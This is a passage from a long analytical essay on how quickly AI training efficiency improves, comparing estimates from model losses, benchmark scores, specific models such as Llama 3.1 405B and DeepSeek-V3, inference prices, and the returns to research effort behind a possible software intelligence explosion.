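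A laboratory may also choose not to use a method that does save compute. Meta says it chose a dense design over mixture-of-experts, and simple post-training over more complex reinforcement learning, to keep training stable and easy to scale. This caution is understandable because training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, which would cost over $60 million at $2 an hour. If a developer adds ten untested changes to such a run and it fails, they may not be able to tell which change was responsible.

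A developer can pass up a large saving. Meta trained Llama without mixture-of-experts, although other companies had already published such models and the design probably saves a factor of 4 or more. Llama also lacked Muon, which came out only months later and was used in very large training runs in 2025.

Some methods also look useless until someone tries them in a large model. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory attention needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 on models so small that memory was hardly a constraint, and its value became clear only later. Josephson concludes that finding the largest savings takes a lot of compute.

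A change in training can also help a small model but not a large one. Meta found that finishing the training of its 8-billion-parameter Llama model on practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks raised its scores on them by 24.0% and 6.4%, but the improvement was negligible for the 405-billion-parameter model. Testing only the small model would have overstated the benefit for the large one.

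But untried methods can't justify the factor of 200. Dozens of teams could afford to try published methods in a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the reward for success would have been enormous. The exception is a method that helps only in much larger runs. Such a method wouldn't produce a cheap copy of Llama, so the absence of a cheap copy isn't evidence against the method.

### Savings spent on smaller models

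The leading laboratories may have used their savings to make models cheaper to run instead of better. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, infers the sizes of closed models from their speed and price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also ran two or three times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, the version in between. Erdil estimates that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, GPT-4o about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Demand had grown so quickly that running models had become a large part of the cost, which made it worthwhile to train a smaller model for longer.

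The Chinchilla constants give an idea of how large a saving this could hide. Suppose a developer wants to match Llama's loss with a dense model an eighth of the size, roughly Erdil's estimate of GPT-4o's size relative to GPT-4. The smaller model needs about 20 times as much text and about 2.5 times as much compute to train. A laboratory with a secret multiplier of 2.5 could therefore have used all of it to shrink the model, and the scores would not have shown it.

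The calculation also requires more than 300 trillion tokens, far more good text than anyone has. The laboratories must have had some other help, and Erdil thinks they distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. So there were probably some hidden savings in the closed models of 2024, but a factor of a few is much more plausible than a factor of 200.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The usual formula puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 11.5 times less than Llama's. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a slightly different formula and gets 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

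DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours and Meta used 30.84 million, a ratio of 11.1, which is close to the ratio of their FLOP. Dividing each FLOP figure by the hours gives about 330 trillion useful operations per second on each of DeepSeek's chips and 340 trillion on each of Meta's. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, but its H800 chips had slower connections than Meta's H100s, and mixture-of-experts models need a lot of communication between chips. These effects seem to have roughly cancelled out, so almost all of the difference in hours comes from DeepSeek doing fewer operations.

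DeepSeek tested both models before post-training, with the same software:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| MATH | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.8 | 64.4 |

Loss per byte can be compared across models with different tokenizers, unlike loss per token. If the two losses were equal, DeepSeek's multiplier over Llama would be 11.5. Llama's loss is lower by only 0.006 bits per byte, or about 0.016 per token, but at this scale even that takes a lot of compute. By the Chinchilla constants, closing that gap would take 2.2 times as much compute, which would reduce the multiplier to about 5. Those constants come from much smaller runs on other text, so the multiplier could be anywhere between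 5 and 11.

DeepSeek-V3 scores far higher on MMLU-Pro despite using less compute. The slope from Mertens and colleagues converts its lead into another factor of 4.6 in compute, which brings the multiplier to about 50. The same pair of models therefore gives a multiplier of 5 or 50, depending on whether one asks Nesov's question or Helm-Burger's.

In one of DeepSeek's experiments, the two measures gave different results. The experiment tested multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict more than just the next token and was on Helm-Burger's list of ideas that might or might not work. In a test model with 229 billion parameters, it left the loss on the Pile practically unchanged (0.658 without it, 0.657 with it), so by Nesov's definition it saves no compute, but it raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7.

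The comparison is also a rough check on the scaling law that Tian and colleagues fitted to mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 uses 1 in 32 of its experts and trained on nearly as much text as Llama. For this model, the formula predicts a roughly 13-fold saving from mixture-of-experts alone. The observed saving is only 5- to 11-fold, even though it includes DeepSeek's other improvements, so the formula probably overestimates the saving somewhat at this scale.

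DeepSeek-V3 doesn't fully support either side. It used 16 times as much compute as the missing model in Nesov's prediction. But if Llama already had a multiplier of 5, a further multiplier of 5 to 11 brings the total to between 25 and 55, above the top of Nesov's range. Better data may account for some of the excess. Nesov later guessed that the multiplier since GPT-4 was about 3, "except perhaps for DeepSeek-V3". The broader count gave Llama a multiplier of 50, and a further 11.5 brings that to nearly 600, not far from the 490 that came from multiplying separate gains. Using the MMLU-Pro figure instead would bring the total to more than 2,000, but MMLU-Pro is one of the tests where DeepSeek-V3 did best against Llama, and it did worse on reading comprehension.

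The often-quoted price of $5.576 million covers only the official training run, at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, and excludes all the earlier research and test runs. DeepSeek also used its reasoning model R1 to generate post-training data. That data doesn't affect the table above, but it makes the finished model look better.

### The smallest run that matches Llama today

Two years on, the answer to Nesov's challenge depends on the test. Small models have become very good at reasoning. *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model whose reasoning version beats Qwen3-14B on average, and Qwen3-14B in turn beats Llama 3.1 405B in mathematics and science. Recent small models have trained on very different amounts of text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) lists up to 9 trillion tokens for Llama 3.2 1B and 36 trillion for the 8-billion-parameter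 Qwen3. Training a model of Nanbeige's size on those amounts would take between 1.6 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 60 to 240 times less than Llama 3.1 405B took.

This is about the size of run that Nesov said should exist if Helm-Burger was right. Going much smaller doesn't seem to work yet. *Exaone 4.0 1.2B*, a page from Opper, which sells access to models, lists that 1.2-billion-parameter model at 50% on MMLU-Pro and 42% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Llama scored 73% on MMLU-Pro and 51% on the full GPQA.

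Much of the apparent saving comes from reasoning at length before answering. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports GPQA Diamond scores of about 76 and 90 for NVIDIA's two efficient open models, but they write around 15,000 tokens per question. Llama also wrote out its steps, but it had no training in long reasoning. If long reasoning is worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, as Ho and Berg estimated, the apparent saving falls from a factor of 60 to 240 to a factor of 6 to 24, which is close to DeepSeek-V3's multiplier. Better data could easily account for a factor of 2 to 4 of what remains.

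Distillation also accounts for some of it. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 took about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, but in post-training it was trained to imitate one of two larger Qwen3 models. The bigger of the two uses 22 billion parameters per token, and if it trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, it took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Including the larger model's compute makes the small model's total several times higher.

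Factual knowledge is much harder to compress into a small model. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report from the French company Mistral, gives pretraining results for a 3-billion-parameter model that Mistral pruned from one with 24 billion. The small model scores 60.1 on MATH, above Llama's 49.0, though the two tests used slightly different prompts. On TriviaQA, it scores 59.2, below Llama's 82.7.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates how many parameters a model has from how well it recalls facts. For four versions of Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi models, the estimates fall between 0.7 and 1.4 trillion. They are less accurate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The estimate is 0.18 trillion when the model answers directly and 2.2 trillion when it reasons first. But the method wouldn't work at all if a 3-billion-parameter model could recall as many facts as Llama.

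On reasoning tests, the smallest training run that beats Llama probably used a few times 10^23 FLOP, and a user who wants mathematics problems solved may reasonably care only about those tests. On factual knowledge and loss on ordinary text, the smallest run shown to match Llama in a direct comparison is DeepSeek-V3's, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Nesov asked about perplexity and had set aside reasoning models as a "better choice of ways of answering questions", so the prediction still fails by his own standard.

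### Evidence from 809 models

Single comparisons depend on which models one picks. Mertens and colleagues instead analysed 809 models that developers released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models. They fitted this formula to the MMLU-Pro scores:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures what one company does consistently better than others. The remainder is specific to each model. A term x corresponds to a compute multiplier of 10^(x/0.79), so the latest period's term of 0.692 corresponds to a multiplier of about 7.5.

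The results appear to favour Nesov. Compute explains 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models at the start and end of the data, compute grew about 5,000-fold, while shared progress contributed only the factor of 7.5. The developer terms also fit the view that no developer had private techniques that made its training much more efficient. They put OpenAI at 2.2 times and Anthropic at 1.8 times Meta's efficiency, though the margins of error are so wide that the real differences could be much larger, or zero.

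Away from the frontier, the numbers are closer to Helm-Burger's. Some developers are up to 61 times as compute-efficient as the small developers that serve as the baseline. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. The compute used in the smallest training run to reach a fairly low score of 15% fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by a factor of almost 8,000 when small developers are included.

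However, these large factors don't reflect better algorithms alone. The developer term also includes the effects of datasets and teacher models. Microsoft, which has the factor of 61, trained its small Phi models largely on text written by larger models. The 50-fold fall ends with NVIDIA's Minitron 4B, a pruned copy of a bigger model, and the count leaves out the compute used to train the original. The factor of 41 also includes any errors in the compute figures and the effects of developers tuning some models for other purposes.

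The finding about the frontier relies on questionable compute figures. The figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, about 100 times Llama 3.1 405B's, and Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. When they repeat the analysis without these estimates, DeepSeek-V3 is the best model. But they put its training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the formula gives for all 671 billion parameters. Counting only the 37 billion parameters active for each token gives 10^24.5 FLOP.

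This mistake greatly changes how much of the improvement is attributed to scaling. Between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3, the log-odds rose by about 1.8. Scaling accounts for 1.5 of that (about 80%) with the higher compute figure, but only 0.5 (about a quarter) with the correct figure and the same slope. Correcting the compute of every mixture-of-experts model would change the slope too, so the quarter is only a rough indication, but the check doesn't confirm that compute dominates, as it was supposed to.

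The 7.5 also depends heavily on which models are included. Mertens and colleagues fitted the formula separately to major developers' 61 larger and 61 smaller models. The same conversion gives a shared-progress factor of about 50 for the larger models and 1.7 for the smaller ones. Errors in the compute figures flatten the slope for large models, and a flatter slope inflates the multiplier, so the 50 is probably too high. I would conclude little from the three numbers except that progress in those two years was well above zero.

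### Unpublished methods since 2024

Helm-Burger conceded during the original exchange that the leading laboratories didn't seem to have more than a twofold advantage over published methods. That may no longer be true. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that, after spending nine months rebuilding its architecture, optimizer and data, Meta can reach the same capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute needed by its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick. Meta adds that the new recipe is significantly more efficient than the leading base models it could compare with.

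Maverick uses 17 billion parameters for each token, and Meta trained it on about 22 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A tenfold saving would reduce that to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the same figure as in Nesov's prediction. Maverick's pretraining results were roughly level with those of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 flagship, so if the claim is right, Meta could now train a model similar to the 405B with about half a percent of the compute it originally used.

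Meta's factor of 10 is far from certain. Meta estimated it by fitting a scaling law to a series of small models, so it has the same weakness as other gains measured at small scale. The baseline is Meta's own earlier recipe, which may not have been strong, and the factor includes gains from better data. Meta also hasn't published the new recipe, so other developers can't retest it.

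## How fast does the compute needed for a given benchmark score fall?

Meta's tenfold saving over Llama 4 Maverick in roughly a year is in line with other estimates based on benchmark scores. In most of them, the training compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of 3 to 20 each year, compared with about 3 in estimates based on loss. The benchmark-based rates measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that an earlier model already had. They probably overstate how quickly the core training methods are improving, because they also reflect better data, distillation, training aimed at the tests and longer answers.

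### A line through the cheapest models

The simpler of the two main methods starts with a benchmark score and the first model to reach it, then finds each later model that reached the same score with less training compute than any model before it. The slope of a line through these models, on a graph of log compute against release date, gives the yearly saving.

Aaron Scher used this method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), with models from March 2023 to September 2025. The compute estimates came from Epoch AI and the scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Scher drew a line for each score at five-point intervals on the index. On the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. It falls by a factor of 57 a year in a weighted average of the lines, with weights Scher chose partly by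 how many models each line had.

The individual lines disagree wildly, as a selection of them shows:

| Index score | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 70 |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 7 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | 17 |
| 40 | 6 | 17 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1 |

The line at 45 covers less than seven months. It starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, but training methods didn't improve that much in a week. Removing Grok 3 doesn't solve the problem, because the line still falls more than 3,000-fold a year. Leaving out the whole line lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25 but hardly changes the median, so the median is the safer estimate.

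The results get much worse when less certain compute estimates are included. The trend line for a score of 50 then starts with Grok 4, covers two months, and shows the required compute falling by a factor of 26 quadrillion a year. Scher gave that line no weight. One commenter called the method unreliable because of results like these, but agreed that a factor of 3 a year was too low for catch-up progress. Scher's overall estimate is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

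A comparison of two Qwen models from Alibaba is easier to interpret. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and scored higher when it reasoned before answering. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 40 a year. But the newer model costs more to use, because its price per token is similar and it writes many more tokens.

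### A statistical model of score, compute and date

The other method fits a formula to all the models at once. It needs a measure of capability that works over several years, and most benchmarks become too easy long before then. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, now the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that:

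score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the training recipe, including its data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share a recipe but differ in compute. The average estimate was 0.168. They then used this value to calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting a year's improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

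The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20, with intervals that together run from 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Part of the reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) point out in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. The larger models therefore had more parameters but no more data. Adding compute this way improves scores less, which lowers k and inflates the estimated rate of progress.

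Whitfill and colleagues made their own estimate from METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, it grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.45, so a 3.3-fold longer horizon takes about 14 times as much effective compute. Actual training compute grew about fourfold a year, so better methods and data account for the remaining factor of about 3.5 a year. The exponent comes from only two families, and for Qwen the team inferred the horizons from ordinary benchmark scores.

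The main estimates and some alternatives are:

| Source | Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | Lines through the cheapest models, median | 16 | 2 to 30,000 across lines |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | k from Llama families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Same paper | Lines through the cheapest models, median | 10 | 2 to 400 across lines |
| Same paper | Regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
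| Same paper | k from all models together | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizon | 3.5 | 2 to 37 |

The correlation between date and compute, which also made the loss-based estimates noisy, affects two of these figures. The 2.7 is probably too low, because a slope fitted to all the models attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better recipes. The regression that produced 20 can easily misattribute gains too. Anson Ho's guess of 10 a year is reasonable given this table.

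*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a more recent and much lower figure, a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. It pools four earlier estimates, giving half of the weight to one based on the price of running models. The other three are based on language-model loss, image recognition, and the small set of scale-independent improvements measured by Gundlach and colleagues. None of the four measures the training compute a language model needs for a given benchmark score, so the lower figure doesn't contradict the higher ones.

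### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Comparing two models with similar training compute provides a check that doesn't rely on fitting a line to a few record-setting models. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from August 2025, has 20.9 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion of them for each token. Its training took about 210,000 H100 chip-hours. If those chips ran as fast as Meta's did for Llama 3.1 405B, the training used about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, used about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020.

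By the usual formula for training compute, gpt-oss-20b must have processed about 12 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as GPT-3, with about a fiftieth as many active parameters.

The newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. To convert that lead into compute, Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rise with pretraining compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models, and estimated that the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Over the five years and two months between the two releases, this compounds to a factor of between 37 and 4,300. Helm-Burger's figure of 1,000 is within that range and corresponds to a factor of about 3.8 a year.

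The conversion has errors in both directions. Later GPT models had better training recipes as well as more compute, which makes compute look more useful than it was and the saving look smaller. Other errors make the saving look larger, because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model while GPT-3 answers directly, and because the comparison uses a single exam that developers have known about since 2020.

### Why scores improve faster than loss

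The two kinds of estimate differ partly because post-training can raise a benchmark score without necessarily improving the loss on ordinary text. Benchmark scores also depend strongly on the choice of training data. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on Byrnes's essay, gives an example from HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Google DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, match the scores of the 2023 Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models with less than a tenth of the compute.

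The commenter offers this as a large saving that needed no distillation or synthetic data, and it is one, but the more efficient models are the older ones. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia both used the Pile, which also gave poor results on everyday questions in Patel and Han's experiment. A tenfold gap can therefore come from the developers' choice of training text rather than from two years of progress. If the inefficient model comes first, a line through the models that needed the least compute will show the gap as rapid improvement.

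Developers who set a new record also have good reason to use more compute than necessary, because they want the best model as soon as possible and can't know in advance how little would be enough. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues note that a careless analyst could compound this fivefold saving monthly and get a yearly gain of 5^12, or about 240 million.

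The evidence that distillation explains the rest is surprisingly weak. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 6 a year in their main analysis, which left out models known to be distilled, and by a factor of 5 when they included them. But developers often don't disclose whether they used a teacher or synthetic data, so some distilled models probably remained in the main analysis.

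Scher thinks excluding distilled models is unprincipled, because future developers will also have existing models to learn from. That is right for predicting how soon a small company could match today's best systems, but most of the savings from distillation should be excluded when predicting what the leading company can do next.

### Reasoning and longer answers

Reasoning models added a large gain within a short period. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve of test scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The estimate was about 9 times as much on GPQA Diamond. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models, most estimates were between 1 and 100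 times, with a central value of about 10.

Ho and Berg think the extra training most likely added less than 20% to the original model's training compute. But the longer answers took much more compute to generate. Even without its extended thinking mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and using that mode multiplied the number by another 10 to 20.

Ho and Berg assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which let them divide the gain between that training and extended thinking. The two contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale, so if the total gain is a factor of 10, each contributed a factor of about 3. The factor for training includes some benefit from longer answers, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking turned off.

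A one-off gain of this size can noticeably raise a yearly rate. A factor of 10 over the two and a half years of Scher's data is equivalent to about 2.5 a year, and dividing the yearly rate of 16 by 2.5 to remove it leaves about 6. This adjustment is rough, because many of Scher's lines cover just the last few months of that period.

The benefit also varies by subject. Reasoning produced essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined. Scores barely rose on a benchmark that tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, and on another that tests creative writing. Math scores rose much more, probably because a computer can check the answers, which makes it easier to train models on math problems.

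Post-training compute is harder to count because developers rarely publish it. Scher's figures mostly cover pretraining alone. Scher believes post-training added less than 10% for the vast majority of the models, so leaving it out matters little for them, but Grok 4 is a known exception. The omission will matter more as post-training grows.

The compute used in a single training run can be misleading, as GPT-5 shows. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI got a better model than GPT-4.5 from a smaller final run by concentrating on post-training. But the whole GPT-5 project, including experiments, probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 did. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

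### Training aimed at the tests

A model can also score higher on a benchmark because its developer trained it on similar tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". For instance, a developer might add many multiple-choice science questions to the training data because MMLU includes such questions. This isn't cheating, which would mean training on the actual test questions.

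Older models had seen less training material relevant to the test, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same additional training on relevant tasks before testing it. This let older models catch up on the test's format and subject. Before the correction, newer models got higher MMLU scores for the same pretraining compute. Afterwards, old and new models followed the same scaling law, so the correction removed the entire apparent compute saving on MMLU.

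That result applies only to models from before mid-2024, which include none of the reasoning models behind the fastest recent rates. Training on exam questions does reduce the compute needed for a model that can answer them, which is useful to someone who needs such a model. But the same saving doesn't necessarily apply to everything else the model does. The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b also uses MMLU, so training on exam questions probably explains part of the 2 to 5 times a year reduction it shows.

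Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for the same problem in newer benchmarks. They compared capability estimates from nine benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported with estimates from ten that no developer had reported. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. With their value of k, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of about 2 in compute. Spread over two years, that would reduce a rate of 6× a year to about 4×.

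This is a weaker test than the one on MMLU. A model trained intensively on programming will probably also do well on an unreported programming benchmark, so both groups may benefit from the developers' choice of subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds some evidence of this. Progress sped up on three measures concentrated in mathematics and programming, but not on WeirdML V2, which gives models unusual machine-learning problems and only five attempts to submit working code. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

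### Progress at the frontier

Catch-up progress starts once somebody has shown that a capability is possible. Later developers know what to aim for, can often copy the published parts of the method, and may have the first model's outputs to train on. A company trying to build the most capable model has none of these advantages, which may be one reason Mertens and colleagues found far larger savings away from the frontier. A frontier company's saving is the difference between the compute it uses and the compute last year's methods would have needed for the same result.

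Nobody can observe that second number, since nobody trains an outdated recipe at such a scale, but the formula that Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted to capability and compute can be used to estimate it. The best models gained 0.55 capability units a year, of which better recipes contributed 0.30. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to compute growing by a factor of 4.5 a year, which is close to the actual growth rate of frontier training compute. So by this estimate, recipes and compute contributed about equally at the frontier. The same caution about k applies, and the estimate assumes that a better recipe reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

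Progress at the frontier has also sped up. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that it went from about 8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index before April 2024 to 15 afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. These figures include the effect of additional compute, so they don't mean that the rate of savings doubled. But the acceleration is a reason to be careful about applying a rate measured since 2023 to earlier years. A 16-fold saving each year, for example, would compound to an implausible 270-million-fold saving, approximately, over the seven years from 2017 to 2024.

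### The falling price of running a model

A user may care more about what an answer costs than about the compute used to train the model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly that cost falls by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price for those tokens, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems.

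Part of the fall in price comes from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, the paper looks only at open models, which any company can host, so their prices should stay close to costs. The prices of these models fell by a factor of 4.6 or 4.7 a year on the two tests. After also removing a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs, the paper attributes a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, counting data and distillation as part of these. On GPQA Diamond, the 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

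The choice of models matters a lot here too. With all open models included instead of only the best-value ones, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of just 1.2 a year, less than the fall in hardware costs alone. The price also fell much faster for high scores, at about 31-fold a year, than for low ones, at 1.7-fold.

Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model is best rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models are larger or write longer answers. This happens even as last year's best score gets cheaper to match.

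The price of an answer can fall while the training compute behind it rises, so the factor of 3 is weak support for the similar estimates from training compute. Tadepalli cites a rule of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson that a developer can make a model about ten times cheaper to run, at the same performance, by using 10 to 100 times as much compute to train it.

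## What do the rival answers imply for future progress?

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training compute today. It would take 10^24 FLOP in about 18 years if efficiency improves 1.3-fold a year, in about 4 years at 3-fold a year, and in 2 years at 10-fold. Some evidence supports each rate. Which rate is right also affects whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress without more training compute, and how long a legal limit on training runs would stay useful.

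### Progress at fixed compute

If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a 100-fold fall takes ln 100 / ln g years:

| Yearly improvement | Years for a 100-fold fall | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 18 | Newer model recipes alone, in small runs |
| 1.6 | 10 | Newer recipes and data together, in small runs |
| 3 | 4 | Losses of published models, prices of running open models |
| 10 | 2 | Benchmark scores, including gains from post-training |

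At the chip speed and price used earlier for Llama 3.1 405B, a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $160 million and a 10^24 FLOP run about $1.6 million. The table therefore shows roughly how long a capability takes to move from the budget of a very large company to that of a start-up.

Nesov's estimate of a 5-fold to 20-fold total saving, spread over the time from the Transformer's publication to late 2024, comes to between 1.24-fold and 1.5-fold a year. At those rates, a 100-fold fall in the compute needed would take 11 to 21 years. Helm-Burger's estimate of 1,000-fold comes to about 2.5-fold a year, at which the same fall would take 5 years.

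The rate of 1.3 is slightly above what Patel and Han measured for newer recipes alone, so it leaves out most of what developers do to their data. This slow rate also fits the results of Gundlach and colleagues. Their summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reports a combined gain of less than a factor of 10 from all the scale-independent changes they tested.

The rate of 3 comes mainly from Ho and colleagues' fit to the losses of 231 models. Its interval now runs from 1.5 to 64. The wait would be 11 years at the low end and 13 months at the high end. Training runs were growing while those models came out, so the rate of 3 may include gains that would stop if compute stopped growing.

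Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought estimates that the compute needed halves about every 7 months when training runs grow along with the trend, but only about every 13 months for a run that stays at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought spreads the gains over the eight years from 2017 to 2025, but Gundlach and colleagues' comparison starts in 2012. Over thirteen years, the 155-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP is only about 1.5-fold a year. Nearly all of that gain comes from the invention of the Transformer. If no other invention of that size is on the way, the rate should be slower still, apart from gains in data.

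The rate of 10 is Ho's best guess for catch-up progress, which includes distillation, training aimed at the tests and longer answers. A developer can use all of these to match an existing model's exam scores with less training compute, and might well succeed within two years. Matching that model's factual knowledge with less compute would probably take much longer.

### Returns to research effort

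So far we have treated the yearly rate as fixed, but it depends on how much research is done, and AI systems now do part of it. If they did most of it, a better training method would lead to better or more numerous AI researchers, who would find the next method sooner. Many people call the runaway version of this a software intelligence explosion, because it would need no additional chips.

Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, r. Doubling all the research effort ever spent on a problem multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2.

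Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and the amount of research they do rises in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of total research effort takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. At r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. At r = 1, all doublings take equally long, so progress continues at a steady exponential rate. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, so progress gradually slows even though research is fully automated.

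Cunningham and colleagues argue that full automation isn't enough to cause an intelligence explosion if ideas become harder to find too quickly. This contradicts the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. They call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems alone can make progress speed up, with no growth in human labour or compute. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which capabilities would, in theory, become infinite in a finite time.

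To estimate r from history, one divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort (both as logarithms). This is exact only if both have grown steadily. Tadepalli collects earlier estimates of 0.83 for chess programs, about 1.2 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. Their ranges are wide, and only the range for language models excludes 1.

### A threshold of 15%

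The simple version assumes that twice the efficiency means twice the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and split the feedback loop into three factors:

returns to research effort × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of efficiency > 1

If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

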